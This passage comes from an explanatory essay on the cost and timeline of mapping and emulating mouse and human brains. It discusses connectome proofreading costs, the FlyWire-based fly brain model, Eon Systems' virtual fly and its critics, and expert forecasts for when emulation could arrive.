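The 84-fold gain in proofreading makes the whole map only seven times cheaper. Proofreading falls from 87% of the total cost to 7%, so another tenfold gain would save less than 7% of the remaining cost. The plan doesn't list sample preparation as a separate cost. If a project used the same kind of tape as MICrONS, the tape alone would add $45 million to $90 million, as much as half the remaining cost of proofreading.

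The doubts about the 84-fold figure affect the estimated cost of proofreading. Correcting PATHFINDER's errors at FlyWire's pace would take at least 17,400 person-years, or $870 million. Proofreading would then still account for 29% of the total cost, so better tracing would remain worth paying for.

The result for time is similar. Payne's version of the Wellcome plan for mapping a mouse brain by electron microscopy allows five years for imaging and two for alignment and segmentation. Proofreading would add 11 years, the middle of its range, for a total of 18 years if the stages run in sequence. An 84-fold speedup in proofreading would cut those 11 years to about seven weeks and the total to just over seven years. Another tenfold speedup would save only six more weeks.

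On this schedule, a project that began at the start of 2027 would finish in early 2034, the year Zetta AI is aiming for, if it had full funding from the first day and no serious setbacks. Processing the images as they arrive would bring the end closer to 2032, and more microscopes would shorten the imaging. But nobody has yet cut and imaged a whole mouse brain at this resolution, so unforeseen problems may well delay the first attempt.

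Cheaper imaging, segmentation and storage would make proofreading the largest cost again. Payne expects light microscopes to image expanded tissue for a tenth of the price and efficient networks to cut segmentation costs 10- to 100-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues mention compression methods that shrink image data by a factor of up to 128. Together, these improvements would cut the combined cost of imaging, segmentation and storage from $2.1 billion to between $46 million and $118 million. Proofreading would add $167 million, or 59% to 78% of the new total of $213 million to $285 million, which fits Schons's "low hundreds of millions". A mouse brain for $100 million therefore requires nearly every stage to improve at once.

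### The human brain

The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse brain and 2,400 times its volume. At 3.5 hours per neuron, the figure attributed to H01, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years of full-time work. The actual time with H01's methods could be several times longer, because 3.5 hours is too short for the number of corrections each neuron needed.

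An 84-fold reduction would leave 1.8 million person-years, or about $90 billion at $50,000 each. The other stages would then cost far more. For those stages, the table scales the mouse's costs by volume. The last column also includes the effects of the cheaper microscopes, the hundredfold saving in segmentation and the 128-fold compression.

| Cost ($ billion) | 2023 methods | Proofreading 84 times cheaper | Other stages cheaper too |
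|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 720 | 720 | 72 |
| Alignment and segmentation | 1,920 | 1,920 | 19 |
| Storage | 2,400 | 2,400 | 19 |
| Proofreading | 7,500 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 12,500 | 5,100 | 200 |

Automating proofreading alone cuts the cost by a factor of only 2.5, to about $5 trillion. All the savings together reduce it to $200 billion, about twice what Schons gets by multiplying the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000. Neither figure is a real budget, because both apply savings that researchers have shown on small samples, or only predicted, to a brain more than a million times the size of H01.

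A project to map a human brain for $1 billion could spend only about one cent per neuron. Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute, who worked on MICrONS, told Zimmer that the human brain feels "outside the range of what is possible" for now.

### What an emulation needs besides a map

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole-brain emulation that called for three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a model, and running the model on a computer. Most of the information the model needed about each neuron would come from the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues also list three, but theirs are recording activity in a living brain, mapping its structure, and building the model. Recording is now a separate requirement because nobody yet knows how to work out what a neuron does from its shape and connections alone.

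Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Schons estimates that about 20 graphics processors could run a simple model of every neuron in a mouse brain, and 20,000 could run a human one, although moving data between processors would slow the simulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 processors at 1/120 of real-time speed. They had no wiring diagram, so they estimated the connections from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells.

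According to the summary of the 2025 survey, experimental data is the main barrier to better models. Activity data is the scarcest kind. Nobody has yet recorded a whole brain, which the survey defines as more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain and half of the worm's neurons, and they usually last minutes or hours. Most track calcium, which changes too slowly to show every electrical pulse.

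In the mouse, the best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. Recording all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would give 14 billion, 700 times as many. More microscopes will not close this gap, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage the tissue they enter. Researchers can spend years imaging a dead brain, but they have to record activity while the animal is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of large brains to arrive well before complete recordings of them.

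One proposal is to learn the rules that link structure to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply those rules to a mouse map. Schons calls this approach speculative and underexplored. The fly is the best animal to test it in, because its wiring has been fully mapped and scientists can switch chosen neurons on and off.

### What the fly's wiring predicts

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used FlyWire's map to build a model with more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, describe how it works. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when its voltage passes a threshold. Between firings, the voltage *V* follows

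τ · d*V*/d*t* = *V*₀ − *V* + *g*,

where *V*₀ is the resting voltage, τ sets how fast the charge leaks away, and *g* is the input from other neurons. When a partner fires, *g* jumps by

*w* × (number of synapses) × (+1 if the partner excites, −1 if it inhibits),

and then fades. Suppose a neuron receives 20 synapses from an excitatory cell and 15 from an inhibitory one. If both fire together, its input rises by 5*w*.

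The synapse counts come from the map, and the signs come from the neurotransmitters that Eckstein's network predicted. The group took the electrical constants from earlier studies and fitted only *w*, which is the same for every synapse in the brain. They chose the value at which stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a feeding motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

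They then stimulated other taste neurons in the model, as well as the touch neurons in the antennae that trigger grooming, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Some experiments recorded activity, while others silenced neurons or switched them on with light. The model got 91% of 164 predictions right. It also predicted that one little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding, which experiments confirmed.

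This is strong evidence that wiring can show which neurons take part in a simple response and whether they promote or suppress it. But both circuits run fairly directly from the senses to the muscles and were already well studied. Real neurons often fire without any stimulus, but those in the model fire only when they receive input. The model does not learn. It also leaves out gap junctions and most effects of chemicals such as dopamine, so it cannot represent the difference between a hungry fly and a full one.

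Errors in the map also carry over into the model. FlyWire leaves more than half of the receiving sides of synapses on twigs that aren't attached to a neuron. Fitting *w* can make up for the average loss, but not for some neurons losing more of their inputs than others.

Models improve when they include more than wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system and trained the network to detect motion in video. The map fixed which cell types connect, while training determined properties such as how quickly each type responds. Without any training on recordings of neurons, the model reproduced known features of the motion-detecting cells, such as which direction of movement each type responds to most strongly. Its success depended heavily on having the correct wiring and on knowing whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

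Researchers can also use a map to choose which measurements to make. The fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test one by one. About 0.01% of the pairs, or about 2 million, share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues propose measuring direct effects only in those pairs.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom and then eats. According to Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies has called for agreed standards for such claims.

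Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the system joins Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to an existing model of the fly's body, which has 87 joints. It repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
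3. The software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "walk faster".
4. Separate controllers move the legs, which changes what the fly senses next.

The brain model therefore chooses between actions but does not control the legs directly. Engineers had already trained the walking controllers to imitate real flies. A real fly has more than 1,000 command neurons, but the engineers used only a few and chose by hand how strongly each affects the body. Eon Systems calls the visual input somewhat "decorative" because it hardly changes what the simulated fly does. The company concedes that the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

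Two weeks later, Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that a lifelike walk proves little. They connected a model of the worm's 300-neuron connectome to a virtual fly body and trained a network between the two with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful movements, until the fly walked. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes Srinivas Turaga of Janelia, who thinks that almost any random network might produce a walking fly if connected this way. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests replacing the real connectome with a random one, as a simple control, to see whether the behaviour changes.

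That criticism does not apply to Shiu's original model, which had no trained controller and made predictions about particular neurons. Shiu, who is now head of engineering at Eon Systems, agreed that the virtual fly was not a full copy and preferred to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Zanichelli and colleagues likewise define a simulation as matching what the brain does, and an emulation as doing so through the same internal causes. By that standard, the virtual fly is a simulation that includes some real wiring.

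### When emulation might arrive

Eon Systems has the earliest target date for emulating a mouse brain. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, a news article from March 2026, reports that the company wants to do it within two years, and calls this timeline ambitious. The most optimistic target for a complete mouse map is the end of 2029, so an emulation in 2028 would have to be built without one.

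Schons expects an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But the costs could be ten times higher, the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay it to nearly 2100 at the latest. The human emulation would be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, not a copy of a particular person.

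In May 2026, the Allen Institute also gave a forecast of three to eight years for emulating the fly and zebrafish brains and a few decades for the human brain. The institute was reporting on the survey that Schons led and its own Anton Arkhipov co-wrote, so its forecast is not independent support. At most about 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so published forecasts tend to come from the same small group.

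These dates could move if advanced AI took over the research, but Schons doubts that it would help as much as people expect. AI can trace neurons and fit models, but someone still has to fix, stain, cut and image the tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast those steps can go. There are dozens of such steps, each depends on the one before, and each can fail. Even if analysis took no time, all of this physical work would remain and would limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes.

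For a human brain, imaging alone would take about 480,000 microscope-years at the speed of the newest beam-deflecting microscopes. Finishing in one year would require 480,000 microscopes, which would cost $240 billion at $500,000 each.

The best reply is that most of this depends on money and machines rather than time. Twice as many microscopes would finish in half the time, and AI could help design and build them. Imaging could also get faster. Transmission microscopes have already gone from about 1.25 million pixels per second to 300 million, and another gain of that size would cut the time needed to image a human brain to 2,000 microscope-years. AI might also learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, which would reduce the need for recordings that nobody knows how to make.

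The reply works well for imaging but less well for finding out what to measure. Scanning destroys the brain, so if a model fails because the scan missed an important molecule, the researchers need a new brain, a new stain and another round of imaging. Learning and memory are harder still, since an experiment on how synapses change over weeks takes weeks, however good the software is. Cautious researchers would also want to succeed with several mice before attempting a human. Advanced AI could plausibly shorten the work from decades to years, but probably not to months, and the shorter estimates depend on someone having already built the microscopes and mapped the first mice.
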